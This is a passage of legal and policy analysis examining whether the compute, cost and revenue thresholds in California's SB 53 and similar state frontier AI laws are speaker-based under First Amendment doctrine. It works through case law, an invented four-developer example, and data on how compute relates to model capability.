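SB 253 sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, and Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys. The court treated reports on both as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that the reports directly served the state's interests in giving investors accurate information and in reducing emissions, so companies must still file them.

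Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers. The court held that reports on other people's conduct were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement probably failed. Companies would have to collect data from their suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court did not think the results would be accurate enough to justify the requirement.

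SB 253 uses the same revenue threshold for all three scopes of emissions, yet the court applied intermediate scrutiny to the rule about emissions from a company's own smokestacks and strict scrutiny to the rule about emissions from its suppliers' smokestacks. If covering only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue had been enough to require strict scrutiny, the court should have applied it to both rules.

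The climate decision gives California only limited help. None of the grounds that Morrison Foerster describes concerned the revenue thresholds, so the judges may have had no reason to consider them. A developer could still ask the Ninth Circuit to treat SB 53's threshold as suspect without asking it to overrule the climate decision.

The ruling on SB 261 is worse for California. According to Morrison Foerster, the court objected that companies would have to predict uncertain future conditions, including new legislation and lawsuits, and make value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject within a framework the state had set. The court held that the law probably failed strict scrutiny, partly because California could have encouraged companies to disclose the information voluntarily.

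To write a frontier AI framework, a company must also assess uncertain dangers and explain how it judges them. California can answer that SB 53 concerns the developer's own products and safety practices, whereas SB 261 concerned how climate change and other people's reactions to it might affect companies. That difference may be enough to distinguish an account of how a developer tests its models from the SB 261 disclosures. It is less convincing for a summary of catastrophic risk assessments, which are predictions. The problem would be the same for a company of any size.

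In the climate litigation, the Ninth Circuit decided only whether to block the laws while the case continues. Either side may still ask the full court to rehear the appeal, and the trial court must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be severed from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, Morrison Foerster says California will probably be unable to enforce any of that law, including the parts that passed intermediate scrutiny.

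### Fifteen restaurants

New York City's calorie rule is the oldest of these examples and comes from the circuit that would hear a federal challenge to the RAISE Act. The first version required calorie counts on menus only at restaurants that already published calorie information voluntarily. In 2007, a federal judge held that federal food-labeling law preempted the rule. The city replaced it with one that covered chains with at least 15 locations nationwide, about a tenth of the city's restaurants, whether or not they had published calorie information before.

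The first rule required a restaurant to speak because it had chosen to speak. That trigger resembles the one the Supreme Court condemned in *Davis*, although the 2007 decision was not based on the First Amendment. The second rule based the duty on how many restaurants the chain had. The frontier thresholds work like the second rule, at least if training a model does not itself count as speech.

The New York State Restaurant Association challenged the new rule, and the Second Circuit upheld it in 2009. The association accepted that calorie counts were factual but objected that its members did not want to tell customers to care more about calories than about other nutritional facts. The court applied *Zauderer* and found the rule reasonably related to the city's interest in reducing obesity. The court did not treat the 15-location line as discrimination among speakers, and the association's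 free-speech argument did not depend on that line.

Restaurants did challenge the size threshold in a later case about salt. In 2015 the city required chains of the same size to put a warning symbol beside any item with more sodium than the recommended daily limit. The National Restaurant Association argued, among other things, that the rule was arbitrary because it left out smaller restaurants selling equally salty food. A New York appeals court rejected that argument in 2017 and also upheld the warning under *Zauderer*. But it reviewed the size threshold under state administrative law, which requires only a rational basis.

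The city explained that chains sell standardized dishes, so a company can analyze a recipe once and use the result at every location, while an independent restaurant that changes its menu each week would have to keep analyzing new dishes. The number of locations measures this difference imperfectly, but it is connected to the duty. A state defending the $500 million threshold would want a similarly concrete explanation of how revenue affects a developer's ability to write a safety framework, especially since even the smaller frontier developers can afford to train a frontier model.

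## Are compute, cost and revenue thresholds content-neutral?

As worded, the compute, cost and revenue thresholds are all content-neutral because none depends on what anyone says. A developer can cross 10^26 operations, $100 million in training costs or $500 million in revenue whether its chatbot leans left or right, and an official can check all three figures without reading the chatbot's output.

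The three thresholds differ in how much they depend on who the developer is. Training compute and cost relate to how a model was made, while revenue relates to the company as a whole, and much of it may come from products unrelated to AI. A court is therefore more likely to call the revenue threshold speaker-based than the other two. On the narrow reading of *Sorrell* and *Citizens United*, a challenger would still have to show that the threshold is a proxy for a preference about ideas, and there is little evidence of that.

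### Would someone else have the same duty?

In *Reed*, Justice Thomas found that a town's sign rules were not speaker-based because a different speaker who put up the same sign would have faced the same limits. The compute threshold passes that test. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, whether that is a software company, an oil company or an individual. Describing a class of persons doesn't make the statute speaker-based, because a legislature can phrase any rule about conduct that way, just as it could phrase a speed limit as a rule for people who drive.

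The revenue threshold fails the test. Suppose Google and a startup with $20 million in sales release identical models. Google has to publish a safety framework and the startup doesn't. Because the statute counts affiliates' revenue, the startup could also move into the tier with heavier duties if a supermarket chain bought it, even if its model, staff and opinions stayed the same.

A challenger can use the supermarket example to show that the tier depends on a company's identity and not on anything the company does with AI, while the state can use it to show that the tier has little to do with any message.

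A cost threshold can work much like a compute threshold, depending on how legislators draft it. SB 1047 valued compute at average market prices for cloud computing, so a company could not have avoided the law by getting a discount on chips. Two developers that used the same amount of compute at the same time would have had the same cost under the bill. The threshold would have worked almost like a compute threshold, except that the number of operations it allowed would have risen as prices fell.

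Coverage under New York's first text depended more on the company, because a developer's total compute spending also counted. If two companies had each spent $10 million distilling the same frontier model, only one that had spent more than $100 million on compute overall would have had duties.

| Threshold | Same duty for anyone who trains the same model? | Could a developer avoid it by changing what its model says? | Could a developer avoid it by training smaller models? |
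|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (10^26 operations) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost (SB 1047's $100 million) | Yes, if they train at about the same time | No | Yes |
| Revenue ($500 million) | No | No | No, but it has no effect below the compute threshold |

### If training is itself speech

The last column of the table points to a problem with compute thresholds. If a court decided that training a model is expression, the compute threshold would be the one most closely tied to speech, even though it looks the most technical. Compute would be comparable to a newspaper's ink and paper, and Minnesota lost *Minneapolis Star* partly because its tax fell only on newspapers that used a lot of them. A developer that had used 0.9 × 10^26 operations would have a reason to stop training, much as a Louisiana newspaper with 19,900 readers had a reason not to grow.

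A cost threshold would be even harder to defend, because it would then resemble the spending trigger in *Davis*, although, unlike that trigger, it doesn't give the developer's rivals any advantage.

Revenue would be less open than compute or cost to the objection that the law discourages expression, since a company cannot get its revenue below $500 million by expressing fewer opinions. But revenue is the most open of the three to an objection about identity and wealth.

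The state could respond that a compute threshold is more like a limit on loudspeakers than a tax on ink. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court upheld New York City's control of the sound system at a Central Park bandshell because the city was concerned about noise, whatever the bands were playing. A compute threshold likewise measures the power of a piece of equipment. But the city could point to neighbors who heard the noise, while a state would need evidence that more compute makes models more dangerous. Minnesota's ink exemption was also content-neutral, and the Court still struck it down.

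Whether a threshold describes a technology or a company probably should not matter much by itself. In the speaker cases, the Court worried that a legislature would use speakers' identity to target their ideas. A legislature could also do that by describing a technology that only its critics used, and it could set a revenue threshold without considering anyone's ideas. The difference matters more to what the state must explain. It has to explain why large models deserve special treatment to justify the compute threshold, and why it treats the makers of identical models differently to justify the revenue threshold.

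### How the revenue line got into SB 53

California's explanation is in its legislative record. The July 8, 2025 text of SB 53 still had no revenue test. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and it allowed the attorney general to redefine the term by regulation from 2027.

A committee added the revenue test about a week later. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes an amendment that limited the term to companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. The stated reason was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The figure came from Anthropic, which had used it on July 7 in a proposal for a national transparency framework.

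By September the bill had its current two tiers. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the developers in the more heavily regulated tier as "better-resourced" and presented the increase to $500 million as a concession to opponents.

Some of this record is awkward for the state. The committee introduced the $100 million test as a response to the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The experts had written that training compute, if legislators used it at all, might work best as an "initial filter" to find developers who needed a closer look. It is hard to see how a revenue test follows that advice, because a company's sales don't indicate what a closer look at its model would find. The experts had also called generic thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because small companies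 could build risky models.

The July draft also contained a finding that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The amendments seem to have deleted it, perhaps because it made a second test for wealth look unnecessary. A challenger could cite the finding to argue that legislators saw even the compute threshold as a way to pick out rich companies.

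Another provision of the July draft goes further. It required the attorney general to tell the Legislature if he decided that less wealthy developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, but it did not let him extend the law to them himself. That is an odd instruction in a safety statute, and it makes sense only if the drafters cared enough about sparing smaller companies to want to decide any exception themselves.

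Still, at each stage from July to September, legislators narrowed the law to reduce its cost to smaller companies or to satisfy critics in the industry. Neither analysis cites a developer's opinions as a reason for the level of the revenue threshold.

### The case for calling the lines speaker-based

A challenger would first point out that perhaps a dozen developers are above both thresholds, few enough that legislators could have listed them by name. These companies are also among the most prominent participants in the public debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The law makes them publish documents on that subject, while nearly everyone else in the debate can say what they like or nothing at all. Revenue separates the companies with the heaviest duties from the rest, and *Citizens United* held that a speaker's wealth could not justify restricting political speech.

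The small number of covered companies is a real problem for the states, for the reasons the Court gave in *Minneapolis Star*. The claim that the laws single out companies with a distinctive message is much weaker, because the covered companies do not share one. Anthropic warned California's legislators about catastrophic risk and asked them to pass SB 53, while xAI is challenging another California disclosure law in court. In *Sorrell*, by contrast, nearly all the burdened companies were promoting brand-name drugs to doctors.

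The thresholds are poorly suited to silencing either side of the debate over AI risk. They don't cover the investors, professors and small developers who say the danger is exaggerated, but they do cover Anthropic, which disagrees with them. They also don't cover the nonprofits that warn of the danger most often. The September analysis lists 56 supporters of SB 53, many of them AI safety groups, and hardly any could ever train a frontier model.

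The challenger could recast the argument as a claim that California took Anthropic's side. Anthropic supplied the original revenue figure. In its letter of support, which the Assembly committee reprinted, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A rival that considers talk of AI catastrophe foolish must now produce the same kinds of documents as a company that takes it seriously. Anthropic also praised the bill for creating "a level playing field", and the Court has twice rejected leveling as a reason to burden political speech.

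This is probably the best viewpoint argument available, but it has several gaps. Anthropic is above both thresholds, so the law does not exempt it. The level playing field in its letter was commercial. Anthropic feared that developers would cut back their safety programs to compete, which is a different concern from helping less popular opinions get heard. The argument is also mainly an objection to what the documents must discuss, and it would be just as strong if every developer in California had to write them.

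The objection about wealth depends on why the state considers a company's money. *Citizens United* rejected one possible reason, that rich speakers have too much influence. The committee analyses mostly give a different one, that poorer companies would find the paperwork harder to afford.

In one passage on the dangers of AI, the committee's staff came closer to the forbidden reason. They wrote that much of the public could become susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors". They added that the high cost of AI development lets a few large companies dominate the market, which makes many of the risks worse. They also quoted a textbook's warning that people who control powerful AI systems may use them to spread propaganda.

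A challenger would certainly quote that passage, since it describes rich speakers, their messages and a public that might believe them. The staff wrote it in their own words and included it in both the July and September analyses, unlike the statement Judge Bernal discounted in xAI's suit over AB 2013, which came from a supporter.

But the fear of propaganda did not make it into SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include persuasion, so a developer would have nothing to report if its chatbot changed the beliefs of millions of people. A court that follows the Eleventh Circuit's approach to Florida's law would not let a staff memo outweigh a neutral text. Vermont's own findings hurt its case in *Sorrell*, but the findings in SB 53's July text are about alerting the public to risks while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

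### The case for calling them neutral

The state would start from the text. A developer that replaced its cautious chatbot with a reckless one, or a progressive one with a conservative one, would stay on the same side of each threshold. In *Turner*, the Court thought it important that the number of channels on a cable system likewise did not depend on the content of its programming.

The argument is sound but covers only the thresholds, so it does not answer the *Riley* objection to the disclosure duties.

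The state's other argument is that it wanted to spare small companies an expense. Minnesota's similar claim about its ink tax failed partly because the state did not spare small businesses outside the press. California's argument is stronger because it had already put revenue thresholds in its climate disclosure laws, which apply to companies in many industries, and in its reporting law for social media companies. Because California uses revenue thresholds this often, another one is weak evidence that it meant to target AI developers.

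The explanation fits the $100 million figure better than the $500 million one. A company that takes in $450 million a year and can afford to train a frontier model is hard to call a startup, and it can afford to describe its safety practices. The state would have to defend the higher figure as a political compromise, and such compromises are often arbitrary.

A challenger who followed Judge Pitman's approach to Texas's social media law would ask which developers had revenue between $100 million and $500 million in 2025. The September analysis does not name any. If internal emails showed that legislators had raised the figure to exempt a developer whose chatbot they liked, the state would have serious difficulty defending the law. Emails showing only that a company had lobbied well would be embarrassing, but they would not prove a preference about speech.

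California's trade associations would be awkward plaintiffs for this claim, because they told legislators that the bill covered too few companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. They could still sue, but a judge may wonder why they had criticized the revenue threshold as a poor measure of risk and nobody had raised a speech objection at the time.

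New York and Illinois copied California's figures, which makes it less likely that either state had its own motive to punish a company for its opinions. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, said "The states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal law would be better, according to Akerman. His preference for a federal law suggests he was not trying to punish a company's opinions, since legislators with that aim would not usually want another government to take over.

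### Where content could enter

A content-neutral threshold can be part of a definition that isn't content-neutral. SB 53's compute threshold applies only to foundation models, which the law defines in part as models designed "for generality of output". A company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a system that only designs proteins would have no duties under SB 53.

This pattern resembles the tax in *Arkansas Writers' Project*, which applied to a general-interest magazine but not to specialized journals. The resemblance gives a challenger little help, because Arkansas named the favored subjects, whereas SB 53 leaves out every specialized model, whatever its specialty. An official might have to look at a model's outputs to decide whether it is general, but in *City of Austin* the Court allowed that kind of inspection of signs.

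New York's exemption for academic research at the state's universities is easier to challenge. It is plainly a speaker-based distinction, because the law treats the same work differently depending on who does it. It also weakens the argument about cost, since some New York universities take in billions of dollars a year and could pay for a safety framework more easily than many companies.

A challenger would cite this exemption as a sign that the legislature did not believe its own theory, as Justice Kennedy did with the exemption for media corporations in *Citizens United*. The challenger would argue that if New York thinks large models are dangerous, it should not matter that a professor trained one.

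New York could reply that the exemption has hardly any practical effect. The California committee noted that academic institutions lack the computing power to do research on the scale of large developers. The state could add that universities usually publish their research while companies often keep theirs secret, which is a reason based on how institutions behave rather than what they think. If a court disagreed, it could strike down the exemption and leave the thresholds in place, which would not help a large developer.

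The statute's definition of catastrophic risk is the part that comes closest to regulating the content of model output. It includes expert-level help with weapons but excludes information available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Applying that exclusion requires comparing the model's output with what is already in libraries and on the internet.

However, this definition determines what a covered developer must write about and which incidents it must report, not who is covered. SB 53 covers a developer that uses enough compute, even if its model cannot generate anything about weapons. The definition therefore supports the argument that the disclosure duties are content-based but adds little to the argument about thresholds.

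That could change if California rewrites the coverage definition. The state's Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and the committee expected the department to consider criteria based on what models can do. Such a test would track danger more closely than a count of operations. But if the law covered any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, officials would have to test the model with biology questions and judge its answers, and a developer could avoid coverage by making the model refuse. Coverage would then depend on the content of the model's answers, and the state would lose the present threshold's clearest advantage.

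A court might still uphold a capability test, since it could treat detailed instructions for making a pathogen as a dangerous function rather than an idea. Legislators could also base the test on tasks such as breaking into a computer network, which can be scored without judging what the model writes. Either way, the state would have to defend choices that it can avoid by using a threshold of 10^26 operations.

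### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI rules focus on the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, rather than on individual models or their uses. One way to identify such a business is by its spending on AI research and development.

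The proposal makes sense as safety policy because many of the dangers SB 53 addresses arise from how a company operates, not from one training run passing a particular threshold. For example, thieves might be able to steal the company's unreleased models, or its staff might be unable to report problems.

The proposal makes the speaker-based label harder to avoid under free-speech law. A law that imposes duties on particular companies fails the test from *Reed* more plainly than one that imposes them on anyone who trains a particular kind of model. If legislators used research spending as the trigger, a challenger could also cite *Davis*, at least if training counts as expression.

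But the label matters less when the duties have little to do with speech. A company-based law could focus on security, internal controls and whistleblower protection, all of which regulate conduct. Banking and insurance laws impose such duties on particular types of company, and nobody expects those laws to face strict scrutiny just because the companies also publish material. A company-based law that mainly required companies to write about catastrophic risk would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

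The TikTok decision also gives the approach some support, because the Court accepted that a special characteristic of one speaker can justify treating it differently. A legislature would need to identify such a characteristic in large AI companies. Their size would probably not be enough, but the fact that they run dangerous research programs would be a better justification.

California's experts raised a practical objection, in the passage that the trade associations quoted, that thresholds based on a whole company can miss small developers with powerful models and catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by applying its revenue threshold only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. This also helps the state on the speech question, since it can say that a company's revenue never brings it under the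 law unless the company has trained a frontier model.

The law already regulates companies in part. Its framework covers a developer's security and internal governance, and its confidential reports cover models the public may never see. Regulating companies more fully would increase the speaker-based risk only slightly if a legislature kept a technical trigger, but considerably more if it relied on company size alone.

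### Who has made these arguments?

No lawsuit appears to challenge a frontier threshold as a speaker-based distinction, and no scholarship seems to attack or defend one on that ground. General writing on AI and free speech mostly concerns whether models are expressive and which disclosures a state may require. Sokhansanj and Arnold, for example, advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect disclosures to products and to avoid imposing the government's view of contested issues. They do not discuss which developers a law should cover.

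The federal government is the other possible challenger. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The following month, the attorney general created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The memo creating it, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the president's complaint that a patchwork of state rules makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". That complaint fits the frontier laws poorly, because their thresholds exempt nearly all startups.

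So far the administration has focused on other statutes and arguments. When the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, it relied on the Equal Protection Clause. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. xAI had made a First Amendment claim that included content and viewpoint discrimination, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

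A later federal proposal aimed at state AI laws also singled out Colorado's, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The Colorado and Minnesota disputes concern what AI systems may produce, and neither is about a frontier law.

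The frontier laws also have some support on the political right, which makes them a less obvious target. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this quickly.

The federal government would be in an awkward position if it challenged the thresholds in a frontier AI law. In the TikTok case, it persuaded the Supreme Court that a statute naming a single company needed no more than intermediate scrutiny, so it would have trouble explaining why a statute that names no company needs more. Congress may also want its own threshold someday, and any rule that made California's suspect would apply to that one too. The government could more easily argue that the disclosures themselves are compelled speech, because that argument does not depend on how many companies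 have to make them.

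## If heightened scrutiny applies, does the threshold help or hurt the law?

A threshold can both help and hurt the law. It makes the law less burdensome because fewer developers have to write about their models. But it exempts developers whose models may be just as dangerous, which makes the state look less serious about the danger. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state doesn't have to solve a whole problem at once, so a threshold will usually help. Under strict scrutiny, these exemptions matter much more, and the $500 million revenue threshold would be harder to defend than the compute threshold.

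If California required a safety framework from everyone who trained a foundation model, including graduate students, a court could fairly call that excessive. A threshold exempts the students, but it doesn't reduce the burden on Google. A large developer could also argue that if California can manage without frameworks from smaller companies, it may not need one from Google either.

### What courts infer from a gap

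The leading recent case on underinclusive speech laws is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county court, mailed a letter asking for contributions, and the state disciplined her. She argued that the rule was underinclusive because a candidate's campaign committee could still ask for money, and the candidate could send the donors thank-you notes.

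Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5-to-4 majority, found it "somewhat counterintuitive" to attack a law for restricting too little speech. But he explained that a gap in a law's coverage can still be evidence against it. The gap may suggest that the government dislikes a particular speaker or viewpoint and is not pursuing its stated interest. The Court suspected this in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where California had singled out violent video games without a persuasive reason. A gap may also show that a law can't achieve its purpose. For example, a state that barred newspapers from naming juvenile defendants, but let electronic media name them, did little to protect the defendants' privacy.

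Roberts called underinclusiveness a "red flag" but wrote that the First Amendment contains no separate rule against it, so a state may begin with its most pressing concerns. Underinclusiveness becomes a problem when the state leaves alone something that affects its interest "in a comparable way". The majority thought a personal request from a judicial candidate put more pressure on a donor than a committee's letter, and it upheld the rule under strict scrutiny.

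A state defending a frontier law would quote Roberts's refusal to punish Florida "for leaving open more, rather than fewer, avenues of expression". But Florida's rule applied to every judicial candidate and had no exceptions for personal requests. A rule that stopped only well-funded candidates from asking for money would be more like the frontier laws, and Roberts might have found it much harder to uphold.

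Other judges may also be less forgiving than the *Williams-Yulee* majority. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017), in the Yale Law Journal, counts the case as only the third in which the Court upheld a law under strict scrutiny in a free-speech challenge. It reports that many commentators thought the Court had watered down the test. Justice Alito, in dissent, called the rule "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag". UC Davis School of Law's *The Significance of the Supreme Court’s Williams-Yulee Decision* quotes Justice Scalia's accusation that the majority applied only "the appearance of strict scrutiny".

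States have an easier time under intermediate scrutiny. In the TikTok case, the challengers objected that Congress left out other apps that could collect just as much data. The U.S. Supreme Court answered, citing *Williams-Yulee*, that the government did not have to address every part of the problem and had a good reason to single out TikTok.

Five months later, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a numerical cutoff in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material that is obscene for minors. The challengers pointed out that children also find such material on social media and through search engines. The Court held that Texas could reasonably conclude that sites with a higher proportion of it are worse for children, and it did not require Texas to prove that a third was a better cutoff than a quarter.

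*Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that *Paxton* has limited impact because no other kind of content is protected for adults but not for minors. That is a good reason to doubt that *Paxton* will extend intermediate scrutiny to other content-based laws, but a weaker reason to ignore what the Court wrote about the cutoff. A state could still cite that discussion once it had persuaded a court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

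### Four developers under SB 53

An invented example shows which comparisons would trouble California. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from its error.

Suppose Alder and Birch each train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Each training run uses 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Cedar and Dogwood each train a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Each of these runs uses 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. None of the four has affiliates or has trained a larger model.

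| Developer | Training compute | Last year's revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1.8 × 10^26 | $600 million | Safety framework; transparency report with risk summaries; incident reports; confidential summaries of risk from internal use; rules on false statements and retaliation |
| Birch | 1.8 × 10^26 | $400 million | Shorter transparency report; incident reports; rules on false statements and retaliation |
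| Cedar | 3.6 × 10^25 | $600 million | None |
| Dogwood | 3.6 × 10^25 | $400 million | None |

If Alder sued, it would argue that Birch's model could be identical to its own, so a failure by either company could kill the same number of people. Requiring less of Birch therefore looks like the "comparable" gap Roberts described. California's best answer is that Birch must still describe its model and report critical incidents. But Birch would report an incident only after it happened, and California never gets Birch's plan for preventing one. Birch's limited budget is a sensible reason to require less of it, and probably a sufficient one under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, Alder would argue that saving a $400 million company some paperwork doesn't justify a gap in a law meant to prevent mass deaths.

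The comparison with Cedar is easier for California. Alder used five times as much compute, so the state can argue that Alder's model is more dangerous. California can also point out that Birch has duties and the richer Cedar has none, which suggests that the law does not simply burden wealthy speakers.

Some small changes to the example would make the law harder for the state to defend. If Cedar used just over 6.4 × 10^25 more operations on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), it would cross the compute threshold and go from having no duties to having all of them.

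Alder could escape all its duties by using a different design. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the formula counts only those. If Alder's model had 1 trillion parameters but used 100 billion for each token, training it on the same data would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

If a dollar bought 10^18 operations, Alder and Birch would each spend $180 million on training, and a cost threshold like SB 1047's would cover both. If compute cost half as much, each would spend $90 million and the threshold would cover neither.

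### How closely compute tracks capability

Training compute is a reasonable but inexact guide to a model's general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, tested this indirectly while building a list of large models in 2025, by estimating language models' training compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates differed from known figures by a factor of 2.2 on average.

With an error of that size, someone could usually still tell Alder from Cedar, but not a model at 0.9 × 10^26 operations from one at 1.1 × 10^26. The test also covered only models built with fairly similar efficiency and left out "reasoning" models, which do extra computation before answering.

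California could reply that every threshold has this problem. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, staff at the Institute for Law & AI compare choosing a threshold to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66 (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025). They write that compute correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, except in some specialized models, and that a compute threshold is hard to evade. They acknowledge that compute is less closely related to risk than a direct test of capability.

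*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened, is more skeptical. It finds that training compute has "limited predictive power as a proxy for risk" because it doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how people use it. A company might keep one model on its own servers and let anyone download another of the same size. The report advises against using compute alone, although it considers compute perhaps the best cost measure. Developers can estimate it before they start training, so they know which duties to prepare for.

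The state could cite that report to show that 10^26 was a reasonable place to start, and a challenger could cite it to show that California's own experts doubted the threshold's connection to risk. Neither the report nor the benchmark comparison settles whether models above 10^26 are much better than models below it at helping with weapons or cyberattacks, which is the comparison a state would need under *Turner*.

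### Why a fixed number becomes a worse fit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimization and new model designs as ways to improve a model without more compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer with Cedar's budget could match Alder's model in a little over two years and still have no duties.

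Developers can also use more compute when a model runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pre-training compute as an example of "how a proxy can go wrong", because reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use have both become more important. Only part of that criticism applies to SB 53, which counts reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 total but not the operations used to answer questions. Cedar could let its model work a hundred times longer on each problem and still fall below the threshold.

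*Beyond Training* (2026) examined existing rules based on training compute and found none that imposed a duty because of the compute a model uses when it runs. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier-level model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs, which requires no additional training. Weil and Arnold's group respond that training compute still matters because, when two models get the same computing time to answer, the one with more training tends to do better.

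OpenAI has already released a newer flagship model, GPT-5, that used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training. The comparison covers only the final training runs. Counting experiments, Epoch thought OpenAI had probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, and it expected the next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

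One reason for the pause was that developers also needed their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A single training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them.

Distillation creates another gap, because it can give a small model some of a larger model's ability with much less compute. The final statutes do not mention distillation or say that the larger model's compute counts toward the smaller model's total.

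Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is over the threshold. In its 2025 list, Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, which is well under the threshold. For a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold.

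A developer knows whether it meets the threshold, but the state might have to take its word. The California experts warned that this can make a law ineffective. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and most published nothing.

### Capable models below the lines

In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 operations. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 had estimates above the 10^26 threshold. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had estimates of less than half the threshold. Epoch could not give a figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but the list shows that the threshold excluded some of the most widely used AI systems of the time.

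A more recent example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek V4*, it is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. By the formula above, DeepSeek would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Training the model on Alder's 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 8.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

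Its scores were nevertheless close to those of leading American models of the time. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that V4 scored 89.8 on olympiad mathematics problems, compared with 75.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91.4 for GPT-5.4. The gap was larger on a test of factual knowledge, where V4 scored 57.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6. Mathematics scores don't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But a challenger could fairly ask why California requires a safety framework from a company whose larger model scored lower, and requires nothing from DeepSeek.

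DeepSeek might not meet the revenue threshold either. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the company's founder focused on research and did not build a revenue-generating business in the year before the release. Revenue from any affiliates could raise DeepSeek's total.

There seems to be no evidence that revenue predicts what a model can do. But the California experts advised legislators to match a threshold to its purpose, and said that revenue or head count could serve to protect startups. On that view, SB 53's revenue threshold is a reasonably good way to spare companies expense but a poor way to identify dangerous models. California would therefore have to persuade a court to judge the threshold by the first purpose, and a court applying strict scrutiny might refuse.

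### More models will cross the compute line

The compute threshold may also come to cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast is uncertain, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80 models for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) separately projected 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028.

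These are counts of models, and one company may train several. But the law firm Baker Botts expects the growth to bring far more companies under SB 53 (*California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*, 2025).

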